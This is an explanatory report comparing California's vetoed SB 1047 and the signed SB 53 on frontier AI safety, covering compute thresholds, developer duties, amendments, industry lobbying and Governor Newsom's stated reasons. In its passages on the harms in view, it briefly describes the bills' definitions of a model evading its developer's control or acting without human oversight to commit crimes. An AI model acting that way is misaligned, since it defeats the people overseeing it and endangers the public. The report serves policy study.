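# California's SB 1047 veto and SB 53: which objections block rules for frontier AI

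## The two bills and how to tell which objection mattered

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 1047 would have legally required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms and to hire outside auditors. SB 53 is milder and mainly requires developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

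SB 1047 divided the technology industry: Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Opponents argued that such rules would burden innovation and startups, deter companies from releasing models openly, intrude on federal authority and help China. A rival view holds that these arguments had little effect, and that lobbying and fear of liability mainly determined the outcome. Comparing the governor's decisions can help separate the objections that influenced him from those that were only repeated often, because he ruled on both bills within a year and both had the same author.

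### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Developers train it on a broad range of data, and users can put it to many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Capability is much harder to write into a statute than generality, because a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested the model. Legislators have therefore used the amount of computation ("compute") that goes into training as a proxy. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off set at a particular amount of training compute.

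Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, little by little, until the model's outputs improve. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation. Both California bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "computing cluster" as linked machines that can in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical peak, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their peak, so a real training run would take longer.

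The bills apply the compute threshold differently. Under SB 1047, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices to count as a "covered model", the bill's term for a model subject to its duties. SB 53 has no price condition. The enacted text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute of the original training run together with any later training by the developer, and it reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

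SB 53's criteria for its own definitions give some reasons to use compute. The law requires a yearly review of those definitions, and the reviewers should aim for ones that let a developer tell early, ideally before training, whether the law covers it, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a company has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance. It does less well on the third, though outsiders can estimate a company's compute from its hardware.

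The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the harm the model could do. It misses a small model trained for a narrow and dangerous purpose but covers a large one that only does harmless work such as summarising emails. Newsom pressed this point in 2024. The Legislature partly conceded it a year later, in a finding attached to SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

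### Open-weight models

Training a model produces a file of weights, which SB 1047 defines as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or modify the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them, which makes the model "open-weight".

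Open release greatly benefits researchers and startups, who can build on a strong model without paying to train one. But the developer can no longer see what users do with their copies, recall those copies, or stop someone from training the safeguards out of them. SB 1047 accounted for this loss of control. Its definition of "post-training modification" expressly included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse, and its shutdown duty covered only the copies that a developer still controlled. Much of the dispute over open release is about how responsible a developer should be for what others do with a model it cannot recall.

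### The harms in view

Both bills were aimed at rare, very large harms rather than at biased hiring software, deepfakes or lost jobs. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone create or use. The term also covered two other things if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill's definitions put no figure on "mass casualties".

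SB 53 is more exact and has no catch-all. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with one of the weapons just named; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act akin to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. Both bills exclude harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere.

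### How a California bill becomes law

A member of either house introduces a bill, and committees in that house hold hearings on it. Committee staff publish an analysis for each hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), for example, analyzes the 20 March version of SB 1047 for a hearing on 2 April 2024. That version differed a good deal from the final one. Authors often amend a bill at this stage to win a committee's votes or reduce opposition. The full house then votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the other house changes the text, the first house holds a concurrence vote to accept or reject the changes.

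The governor can sign a bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it, but he cannot rewrite it. The state constitution, as quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, requires him to return a vetoed bill "with any objections" to the house where it began, which is why SB 1047 has a written veto message. Two-thirds of each house can then override him, which takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. A legislative rule printed by the California State Assembly (2024) allows 60 days for the attempt, not counting joint recesses.

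Vetoes are common, and the Legislature almost never overrides them. Micheli (2025), in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*, counts 931 vetoes among the 6,641 bills that reached Newsom from 2019 to 2025, or about one in seven. The Legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, on the sale of insurance by banks. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, also lists one override of a spending-item veto, in February 1980. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, enough to override. The political scientist Dan Schnur told CalMatters that a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted against him. Thad Kousser, also a political scientist, suggested that legislators are sometimes glad to have the governor kill a bill they would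 rather not oppose in public.

SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the number needed to override a veto, so Newsom's decision was final in practice. Wiener could still do what sponsors usually do after a veto, which CalMatters (2024) describes, and try again in the next session with a bill written to avoid another one.

### From February 2024 to September 2025

Most of the dates below come from two FastDemocracy bill-tracking pages, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote on SB 53.

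| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| August 2024 | Wiener amends it substantially after criticism from industry |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate accepts the amended text, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |
| 30 November 2024 | The session ends without an override |
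| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes it |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes an amended version |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate accepts the amended text, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs it |

Congress passed no law imposing comparable duties in either year. After the veto, Wiener complained that developers of extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", in a statement reproduced in Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. That was still true when SB 53 became law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes an absence of federal standards and a failed attempt by Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. So neither bill would have duplicated a federal statute, and California had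 to choose between its own rules and no legally binding rules.

The final Senate votes were nearly identical, 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53, so the Senate's support for this kind of bill had barely changed. Newsom's overall veto rate also fell only slightly, from 15.7% of the bills that reached him in 2024 to 13.4% in 2025, by Micheli's figures. These small differences don't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

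### Three tests, and what they can show

An objection can affect whether the governor signs a bill and what the bill still contains when it reaches him. Arguments about SB 1047 often conflate these two outcomes. SB 53 became law, but an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a series of cuts made along the way, including one that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. An objection may therefore fail to stop a law but still remove the duties its supporters cared about most. Three tests, applied to each objection for both outcomes, help show which mattered.

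The plainest test is whether Newsom gave the objection as a reason. His veto message is the best single piece of evidence about his thinking, because he had to choose what to put in it and has had to answer for it since. But it is a political document, and a governor can leave out a reason that would embarrass him or present a favour to an industry as a matter of principle. An objection's appearance in the message is evidence that it mattered, and its absence is weaker evidence that it did not.

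Another test is whether the bill's author changed the text to meet the objection, and whether the objectors then relented. It can be applied to the amendments of August 2024 and to the redrafting that produced SB 53. If opponents dropped their opposition after the change, the objection was probably sincere and the change answered it. If they went on opposing the bill, either the change was too small or they had some other reason. The test is more useful for explaining what stayed in a bill than why the governor signed or vetoed it, since an author may give way to a complaint that the governor never shared.

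The remaining test is whether the objection was weaker in 2025, when the outcome differed. An objection that was equally strong in both years cannot by itself explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other, but it may still have been part of the cause. For example, a steady worry about startups could have led him to veto a strict bill but not a mild one. An objection can also be weaker either because the world had changed or because the new text gave less cause for it. In the second case, the evidence is the same redrafting that the test of the text already uses, so it should not count twice.

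The compute threshold shows how the tests work together. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, faulted the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, so this objection passes the test of stated reasons. Yet he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 dropped the price condition and added a revenue test, but it still selected models by size, and smaller models were no less capable of being dangerous in 2025 than in 2024. The threshold therefore cannot by itself explain the veto. At most, it counted against SB 1047 in combination with the strictness of the bill's duties.

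This comparison doesn't prove which objection mattered, because it covers only two decisions by one governor and a great deal changed between them. SB 53 imposed lighter duties, and a new federal administration took a lighter approach to regulation. An expert group had written the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for Newsom, and the Legislature cited it in SB 53. According to the law's findings, the largest developers already routinely published safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one was less of a burden than it would have been earlier. The comparison can therefore rule out some simple explanations, but it cannot measure how much each of the others contributed. The two cases also aren't independent. Wiener had the veto message before he introduced SB 53, so his changes partly reflect what he thought would satisfy Newsom, and he may have given up more than he needed to.

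## What SB 1047 would have required

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between 20 March and 22 August 2024, five from the Senate and five from the Assembly. Some well-known complaints were true of an early version but not of the last one, which Newsom vetoed, so it matters which text a critic had read.

### Which models and which harms

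Under the Legislature's final text, a new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated that cost from average cloud prices when training began. If a company fine-tuned (further trained) another developer's covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and the company became its developer.

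Below that threshold, a modified copy was a derivative model, and the original developer remained responsible for it. The clause on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which is the opposite of how commentators read it.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar figures, which would have changed only with inflation. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected computing to be so much cheaper by then that the dollar figures would determine which models the bill covered. If so, the agency could have narrowed the bill's coverage but not widened it.

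Under SB 1047, mass casualties or $500 million in damage counted as a "critical harm" only if a model caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did too. For a cyberattack to count, the model also had to carry it out or give precise instructions for it.

### From training to release

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections would have had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with great skill and resources. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, while taking account of any disruption to critical infrastructure.

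The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, how it would test the model and its derivatives for unreasonable risk, how those tests accounted for later modification, when it would carry out a full shutdown, and how it would change the protocol. The bill didn't prescribe particular tests or safeguards, but the commitments had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had kept them. The developer had to put named senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year. It also had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could request the full one.

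Before using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, as far as reasonably possible, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. These duties would have covered a company that kept a powerful model for its own business.

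The bill's strictest rule would have barred a developer from using or releasing a model covered by the bill if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" and did not require developers to apply for a licence. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have challenged their judgement in court.

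A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first use or release, and every year after that. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol would be insufficient. From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or the model acting without a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

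### Cluster operators, whistleblowers and public bodies

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to record who a customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for when the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The companies would have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep appropriate records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's training or models.

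The whistleblower rules barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing an employee who went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical-harm risks. Employees could report a breach of the bill's safety duties. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover. The bill as Wiener introduced it protected only reports of non-compliance, and later amendments broadened that protection. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

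A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the technical rules. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have drafted the rules for the board's approval. Developers would have had to follow the agency's audit regulations but only to "consider" its safety guidance.

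CalCompute, a proposed public cloud for researchers and startups, was the least developed part of the bill. If a later budget provided the money, a 14-member consortium would have had to report by January 2026 on how to create it, preferably within the University of California.

### The attorney general's powers

The attorney general could have sued a developer for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Cluster operators and auditors would have faced smaller fines, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations. The attorney general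 could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and no contract could have waived the liability or shifted it to a customer.

Published summaries differ on whether the state could have acted before any harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says that, after the August amendments, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. But the final text ties civil penalties to harm or imminent risk and lists injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, without any such condition. The AI company Anthropic (2024) read the bill the same way in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, listing injunctions before any harm among its remaining concerns. So a developer that never wrote a protocol would probably have avoided a fine, but a court could have ordered it to write one.

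### Reasonable care and ordinary negligence law

Several of these duties were to take "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that this means the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation, and that anyone who falls short may have to pay for the foreseeable harm that follows. California law already required reasonable care of everyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

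Under SB 1047, courts judging an AI developer's conduct would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had faithfully followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have raised the standard expected of developers as the industry improved, without new legislation.

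Brookings concluded that the bill largely clarified existing law, which is fair for the standard of care but understates the bill's other changes. A negligence claim normally follows an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed its duties before training and release, given the attorney general power to enforce them, and required publication and audits.

Ordinary negligence law also might not hold a developer responsible when a third party deliberately misuses its model. Anthropic (2024), in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, compared the case with a terrorist who plans an attack on a laptop. Courts would rightly not blame the laptop's maker, which can't prevent that use. But an AI model can in principle be trained to refuse, so Anthropic argued that its developer has a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. If courts would have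 accepted that argument anyway, the bill would mainly have given them a clearer way to apply it; otherwise, it would have created a new responsibility.

### What changed between February and August 2024

The February text centered on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning one that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. A developer that could rule this out would have certified it under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, all the duties would have applied.

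Later Senate versions of the bill, including an amended text on LegiPlex, called this a "limited duty exemption". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee removed it in June and presented the change as strengthening the bill. Every developer of a covered model now had the same duties, whatever it believed about its model. But no developer had to certify before training that its model was safe, which was the part of the exemption that had alarmed critics.

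The February text would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to issue safety standards, accredit outside certifiers, charge fees and advise the attorney general on violations. Developers without a positive safety determination would have had to "implement" its guidance. In June, amendments placed the division under a new five-member board, and in August the Legislature removed the division from the bill.

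The table sets the main changes side by side.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final text | Who asked, and what they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | February: over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million (in the text by June) | Brookings names no one; it says the cost test kept smaller companies out as computing got cheaper |
| Safety exemption | February: developers that could rule out hazardous capabilities escaped most duties | No exemption (removed in June) | The Assembly privacy committee, which then passed the bill |
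| Fine-tuning by others | May: original developer responsible however much others changed the model. June: a new developer took over at 3 × 10^25 operations | The new developer's fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million (August) | Anthropic had asked for $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater |
| Oversight body | February: Frontier Model Division | No division; nine-member board and existing agency (August) | Anthropic, which then objected to the agency's powers over audits |
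| Civil penalties | February: for any violation, based on development cost without labour | Only for harm or imminent risk, based on computing cost | Anthropic had asked to limit enforcement before harm, and welcomed the narrowing |
| Injunctions | February: only for harm or imminent risk | No such condition | Request unknown; Anthropic saw a risk of overreach |
| Standard of care | June: "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care (August) | Caltech researchers had attacked the bill as demanding the impossible; Anthropic wanted reasonable care judged partly by the protocol |
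| False statements | February: safety certifications under penalty of perjury | Civil liability only (August) | Anthropic asked; Y Combinator had campaigned on the point, and Brookings still described it as an opponent in late September |
| Pricing | February: developers and cluster operators must publish uniform prices | Removed (August) | Anthropic |
| Audits | February: outside audits "as appropriate". June: outside certificate from 2028 | Independent audit every year from 2026 | The Assembly privacy committee asked for compulsory outside audits |

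The end of the exemption and the compulsory audits made the bill stricter, and both originated in the privacy committee. That committee approved the bill 8–0 on 18 June, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The main concessions to industry came in August, at the Appropriations Committee.

In the February text, a court could impose a civil penalty for any violation, but could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text switched these conditions. This removed the threat of a large fine for a paperwork failure and made it easier for the state to get a court order before anything had gone wrong.

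### What Anthropic asked for and got

Anthropic's July letter contained the most detailed requests behind the August amendments. The company refused to support the bill as it stood. It argued that safety science was too young for the state to prescribe methods and enforce them in advance, and noted that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous in many places when first applied to a product launch. It proposed an approach it called "deterrence", in which the state would require developers to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, but let them decide its contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it.

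Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). They met objections from the company by removing the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rules and the perjury clause, setting a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and tying penalties to harm. Anthropic had also called deletion of a model's weights an extreme remedy, and the final text no longer named it.

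Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. The bill kept the rules for cluster operators, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements. It still required incident reports within 72 hours rather than the 15 days Anthropic wanted. It also kept the catch-all category of critical harm, and its whistleblower rules remained broader than Anthropic had asked.

Anthropic gave its final position in an August letter to Newsom, where it described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this. This was still a change of position, since Anthropic had promised support only if the Legislature adopted all its amendments, and the Legislature had adopted only some. Anthropic's objections therefore seem to have been about the bill's text.

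The other opponents showed less sign of this. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. That letter predates the August amendments, so it can't show how the firm judged the final text. But Axios still listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents when it reported the veto. Either the amendments did too little for those companies, or the provisions that changed were not their main concern.

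### Four misreadings

Brookings argued that opponents had misrepresented the bill on four points, and that some of the resulting alarm had influenced the amendments. Its account mostly matches the dated texts, though some critics had better grounds for their claims than it acknowledges.

When the Caltech researchers criticised the bill, it asked developers for "reasonable assurance", and said expressly that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Yet one claim was that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of their model could ever cause a catastrophe, which the researchers called "virtually impossible". The February wording was more demanding, because a developer could avoid the main duties only by ruling out even the possibility that its model might come close to a hazardous capability. But a developer could always accept the duties instead. Brookings thought the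 eventual change to "reasonable care" probably made the standard somewhat less rigorous but more familiar to courts.

Y Combinator, a startup investor, helped spread another claim, that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury in California requires someone to willfully state that information is true while knowing it is false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified. The version of 20 March also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error in time and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The risk of prison was therefore small even before August, and the final bill had no criminal penalties.

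The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the shutdown duty, or "kill switch", would destroy open-source AI because developers can't switch off copies that other people hold. The June version limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and Brookings noted that derivatives included unmodified copies. But that version also listed "a covered model" without the limit, so a careful reader could have worried that the duty extended to other people's copies. The final text applied the limit to covered models too.

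Under its final thresholds, SB 1047 would not have applied directly to startups, small businesses or academics unless they spent sums that few of them could afford. Brookings called the belief that it would the most widespread misreading of the bill. But Brookings is wrong that the bill originally defined covered models by computing power alone. The February text also covered any model with performance similar to one trained on 10^26 operations, which could have included an efficient model from a small company. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" had some basis, because the June version set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, although its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already excluded ordinary projects. The $10 million minimum was added after the firm wrote its letter.

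## The veto and the reasons Newsom gave

SB 1047 reached Newsom after the Assembly passed the final text 48–16 and the Senate accepted it 30–9. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly vote that day as 41–9, probably because members can add their votes after the roll call if this doesn't change the result. Some later accounts are off by one vote in each house. By the official count, 16 of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote. In the Senate, the noes rose from one in May to nine in August, although Wiener had softened the bill in between.

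Newsom then had a month to decide. Industry figures on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office heavily during that time, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

### The remarks at Dreamforce

Newsom discussed the bill publicly on 17 September 2024 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, as Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports. He said of California's position in the industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly affect the state's competitiveness. *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), by the law firm Covington & Burling, reports that he expected the chill "particularly in the open source community".

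Newsom was also weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" than SB 1047. On the conference stage, he signed several bills against deceptive altered content, showing the audience what kind of bill he preferred.

In the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Newsom said he felt a deep sense of responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters share. He had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage for and against signing SB 1047. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that the fate of such a bill depends on how persuasive the last caller was.

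That last remark may have been half a joke, but it fits what the political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED. He said few people in Sacramento have the technical knowledge to predict how such a bill would affect the industry, so a governor who hears many people in the industry call it dangerous may decide that a veto is safer. If that explanation is right, Newsom could have vetoed the bill without a settled view of its compute thresholds or any other provision.

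Observers took the Dreamforce remarks as a bad sign for the bill. Its chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The remarks are a useful check on the veto message because Newsom made them before he had a decision to defend. He talked about innovation, open source, competitiveness and speculative risks. In the published remarks, he did not complain that SB 1047 covered too few models.

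### What Newsom wrote in the veto message

Twelve days later, Newsom made that complaint central to his case for the veto. He opened his message by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then said the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and computation needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also wanted rules that could adapt. The bill was weak on this point because no agency could lower its cost threshold, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature acted again.

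Newsom next criticized the bill for ignoring where and how people use a system. He said it took no account of high-risk environments, critical decisions or sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is only partly accurate. SB 1047 put its main duties on the developer, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had none of those duties. As thezvi pointed out, the bill did not regulate functions at all. But Newsom was right that a developer's duties would have been just as heavy if its model did nothing except answer those questions.

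Finally, he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but in context it seems to mean a study of how fast the models are improving and what dangers are likely to follow. His examples of properly grounded work were the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

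Newsom briefly raised possible harm to innovation twice. He wrote that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and he closed by warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He did not mention China, open source or startups. The omission of open source is the most surprising, since he had singled it out at Dreamforce. He certainly had that worry and still left it out, so an omission from the veto message is weak evidence that an issue did not concern him.

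Newsom also rejected the opponents' argument that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, writing, "I disagree." He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it rested on evidence. Covington & Burling contrast this with Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had called for a unified federal approach. Members of Congress had publicly asked Newsom to veto the bill, but he did not adopt the argument that the matter should be left to the federal government.

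Newsom did not object to the bill's audits, shutdown capability, 72-hour deadline for incident reports or penalties, or to any of its other specific duties. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only to describe it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face clear, enforceable and severe consequences. thezvi found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill's main requirement was a safety protocol.

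### The bills he signed and the experts he appointed

Newsom did not want Californians to take the veto as a refusal to regulate AI. On the same day, the Office of the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a summary of his other AI measures. The summary gives the total of AI bills he had signed in the past 30 days as 17, but its list has 18 entries.

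| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on AI-altered political advertisements; make large platforms remove or label deceptive election content; lengthen the period in which distributing it is illegal |
| Sexual imagery | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Extend child pornography law to AI-made material; make some fake sexual images of real people a crime; make social media platforms provide a way to report and remove them |
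| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Restrict digital replicas of dead performers, and contracts that give away rights to a living person's likeness |
| Disclosure by developers | AB 2013, SB 942 | Require developers to describe their training data, and to make AI-generated content identifiable |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Require providers to disclose AI-written messages about a patient's care; limit the use of AI in health plans' coverage decisions |
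| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Bring AI into the curriculum frameworks; set up a working group on AI in schools |
| Definitions and privacy | AB 1008, AB 2885 | Confirm that privacy law reaches personal data held in AI systems; set one legal definition of AI |
| State government | SB 896 | Requires the state to study AI threats to critical infrastructure and to disclose its own use of AI in communications |

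Most of these laws deal with a particular use of AI and a harm that was already happening or easy to foresee. SB 896 is the closest to SB 1047 in subject, because the threats it covers include those that could cause mass casualties. But it directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to study those threats. The office was already examining the energy sector with frontier model companies, and Newsom told it to study water suppliers in the coming year and communications soon after. None of the 18 laws requires a developer to guard against a catastrophe.

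The pattern is consistent with what Newsom had said about surgical bills. That year he also signed a bill that the industry opposed. SB 976 limits "addictive feeds" for minors, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it.

Newsom also announced a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly attacked SB 1047's shutdown requirement; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, almost exactly what he had found missing from the bill. He promised to work with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

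### Whether the stated grounds were the real ones

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe the veto message. Their main argument depends on whether Newsom would have been more likely to sign the bill if Wiener had removed the cost condition and lowered the compute threshold, so that it also covered smaller models. thezvi thought the answer was obviously no, and that Newsom would have been more likely to veto the broader bill. thezvi instead attributed the veto to concern for the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some mixture of these.

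The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that anyone in California believed Newsom's stated reason, that the bill left smaller models alone. She thought there were reasonable arguments against the bill, but that this was not one of them, since exempting cheaper models kept barriers low for startups. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just faulted the bill for not covering smaller models.

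Another critic, Michael Cohen, noted that Newsom could have told Wiener at any time that the bill did not go far enough. Wiener's account supports this. He told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill moved through the Legislature, although Newsom had met some of its fiercest opponents, including Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors. By the time Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the Legislature had already passed the bill, so nobody could amend it to address his objections.

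Newsom did sometimes negotiate over technology bills he disliked, which makes his silence on SB 1047 harder to explain. When he vetoed a bill that season requiring human operators in heavy autonomous trucks, he said he had offered several amendments that the other side had not accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times. Only Wiener's side is on record for SB 1047, and a governor may have ordinary reasons to stay out of a dispute until a bill reaches him. Still, if Newsom's main worry was that the bill covered too little, he could easily have proposed amendments to broaden it, and he seems not to have done so.

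The veto message is easier to defend if Newsom is read as objecting to regulating models themselves and preferring to regulate what people do with them. A small model that helps run a power grid may then deserve more scrutiny than a huge one that handles customer service. On this reading, his remark about smaller models means that size is a poor guide to where regulation should go, not that he wanted the same bill with a lower threshold or more regulation overall. The thought experiment is then much less persuasive, because lowering the threshold would only have extended a method that he thought mistaken.

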